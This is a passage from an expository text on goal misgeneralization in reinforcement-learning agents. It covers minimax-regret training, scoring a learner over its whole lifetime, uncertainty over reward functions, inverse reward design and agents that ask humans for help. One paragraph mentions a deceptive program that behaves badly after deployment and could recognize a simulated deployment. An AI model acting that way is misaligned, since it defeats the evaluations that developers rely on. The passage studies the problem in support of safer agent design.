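Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents to minimize their maximum regret, using an adversary that chooses levels where the agent's regret is high. They prove that any policy whose maximum regret is within ε of the smallest possible will perform within ε of the best policy in deployment, whatever mixture of the available levels appears there. In their corner maze, all the regret-based methods prevented goal misgeneralization when 1% of the underlying levels distinguished the goals, whereas ordinary training needed about 10%. The strongest adversary, which could edit levels and had access to the highest possible reward in each, still prevented misgeneralization when only one level in 100,000 distinguished them. With a cruder estimate of that maximum, the same adversary did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. The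 method also requires developers to produce distinguishing levels and give a correct reward in them. This would have been easy in CoinRun, but is harder when the developers don't know what they would want in the unfamiliar situation.

### Scoring a learner over its whole life

The proposals so far all rank fixed programs. An agent that keeps learning after deployment could start by going right, notice that it is no longer getting any reward, and look for the coin. Russell and Subramanian's own learning algorithm worked outside the agent, and they called agents with a learning component one of the most interesting open questions.

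The formal definition hardly has to change. A program's internal state can already store what it has learned, and the utility function already covers a whole history. Each environment in the class just has to span the program's whole lifetime, including any change of conditions partway through. The bounded-optimal program is then the one with the highest expected utility across these environments.

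Suppose a life in the corridor has 1,000 episodes. In some lives the coin stays on the right throughout, and in others it moves to the left after 900 episodes. A fixed program that goes right scores 1,000 in the first kind of life and 900 in the second. A learner that misses the coin ten times before it adapts scores 990 in the second kind. If there is a penalty of 0.005 per episode for the computing time that learning uses, the learner also loses 5 in every life.

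| | Coin stays on the right | Coin moves after 900 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Always go right | 1,000 | 900 |
| Go right, but keep learning | 995 | 985 |

The learner has the higher expected total if the chance of a move is above 5/90, or about 5.6%. The designer no longer has to specify exactly what will change, only how likely a change is and how likely the learner is to recover from it. This requires less than listing the possible shifts, but the designer still needs a prior, now over possible lives.

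Which agent does better also depends on how long the agents run. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 in every cycle with one that explores for 80 cycles, earning 0.2 per cycle on average, and then earns 1 per cycle. After 100 cycles the first has a total of about 90 and the second has 36. The second overtakes the first only after 640 cycles, so the agent that settles early does better over a shorter lifetime.

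Learning can fail to correct an agent's initial bias, even over a long life. An agent with a dogmatic prior never tries the action that would show its fear to be groundless. Leike and Hutter describe this as a general problem for Bayesian agents that discount the future. These agents have to start earning reward before they know much, so they rely on their prior and don't explore enough to correct its biases. The learner in the corridor was lucky that its old habit stopped earning reward. If the right-hand end had still given a small reward, a biased learner might never have looked for the coin.

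Adding exploration helps but can be dangerous. BayesExp, an agent Leike and Hutter discuss, comes arbitrarily close to the best possible average performance in every computable environment, whatever its prior. To do this, it has to take some exploratory actions to which it assigns a high probability of being extremely harmful or dangerous. This standard of performance also compares the agent's later performance with the best available from wherever it has ended up, so an agent in a trap it can't escape may satisfy the standard because nothing better is possible there. Scoring the agent by its total lifetime reward would count the loss, but the designer would have to judge in advance how common traps are.

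In principle, lifetime scoring gives a low total score to a deceptive program that behaves badly after deployment, since deployment is part of the program's life. But developers can't observe that part of the score while they are choosing a program. They can simulate deployment, though the result then depends on whether the program can recognize the simulation.

A learner also needs feedback. Rewards often stop when training ends, and an agent that runs past a moved coin then receives no sign that anything is wrong.

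### Keeping the goal uncertain

The remaining approach puts the doubt in the utility function. After training on the original CoinRun levels, an agent could treat "the coin pays" and "the right-hand end pays" as two live hypotheses about what the designers want. The new definition gives each candidate utility function U_i a probability P(U_i) and ranks programs by

Σ P(U_i) · V_i(l, M, **E**), summed over the candidates,

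where V_i is the value according to U_i and the class now includes environments in which the candidates disagree.

Many reward functions fit the rewards seen in training. Suppose the coin is worth a points and the right-hand end is worth 10 − a. Every original level then gives 10 points, whatever a is. More levels of the same kind can never reveal a, just as more examples could not separate the weights in the two-feature model. A reward function is *partially identifiable* when the data narrow it down to a set like this one but not to a single function. Some of the remaining uncertainty is harmless, since doubling all the rewards, for instance, would not change which program is best. But whether a is 10 or 0 determines where the agent should go when the coin moves.

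Listing the candidates doesn't help by itself, because the sum above equals the expected value of a single utility function, the weighted average of the candidates. A program that can't learn more about the goal should therefore act on that average, and if the prior favours the right-hand end, it should go right. Uncertainty about the goal matters when the program can learn more, hedge or be cautious.

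In the corridor, an agent could hedge by visiting both ends. If the extra walk reduces its reward by 0.1, it gets 0.9 whichever candidate is correct. This is better than committing to one end unless the agent is more than 90% sure which candidate is correct. Hedging is impossible when the candidates conflict, for example if one rewards collecting the coin and the other rewards leaving it alone.

In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a cautious method called *inverse reward design*. It treats the designers' written reward function as evidence of what they want, interpreted in light of the environments they had in mind when they wrote it. In their example, the designers write a reward for terrain made of grass and dirt and forget about lava. A robot that later encounters lava infers that the written reward is a poor guide to it. The robot goes around the lava only because it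 also plans for the worse of the plausible rewards. If it maximized the average reward instead, it might cross the lava if its prior implied that lava was harmless.

CoinRun needs a slightly different version, because its written reward function was still correct when the coin was moved. The agent saw only the points it earned, not the rule that produced them. If it could read and understand the rule, the goal would not be ambiguous. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in levels that distinguish between possible goals, but they acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such rare cases. They suggest that future work should treat the goal as uncertain there and reward safe behaviour.

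Asking a person is the most direct way to find out which goal is correct. Let w be the probability that the coin is the goal, and suppose that asking always gets a correct answer but reduces the reward by c. In a single episode where the two goals require different actions, asking gives an expected reward of 1 − c, while pursuing the more probable goal gives the larger of w and 1 − w. The agent should therefore ask if c is less than the smaller of w and 1 − w.

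With prior odds of 1,024 to 1 for going right, w is about 0.001, and the agent should hardly ever ask about a single episode. But an answer can be useful for many episodes. If the agent expects 1,000 more such episodes, a question is worth up to about 0.98 of a coin. The prior then only has to give the intended goal enough probability to make a question worthwhile, and no longer has to rank it first.

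A designer could drop the probabilities and require the agent to ask a question whenever the planned action is bad under any candidate goal. The agent's behaviour then depends on which goals are listed. A list that is too short may omit the intended goal, but if the list includes every computable goal, every action is bad under some candidate and the agent never stops asking. This happens for the same reason that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

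To ask, the agent must also notice when the candidate goals conflict. Trinh and colleagues (2024) study agents that detect unfamiliar situations and can ask an expert for the right action, at a penalty. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that something like this may be necessary if the developers have no access to distinguishing levels. An unfamiliar situation is easier to detect than a conflict between goals, but many unfamiliar situations are harmless, and each unnecessary question incurs the penalty.

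Developers could instead train several copies of an agent and have the agent ask for help when the copies disagree. This would have worked for some of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze agents, whose choice between a yellow gem and a green line depended on the random seed. It would probably have failed in CoinRun, where nearly every copy would have run past the moved coin. Disagreement between copies reveals differences due to chance, but not a bias that all the copies share. To get agents that disagreed about the coin, the developers would have to train some with a different bias, which would require some idea of what the first bias was.
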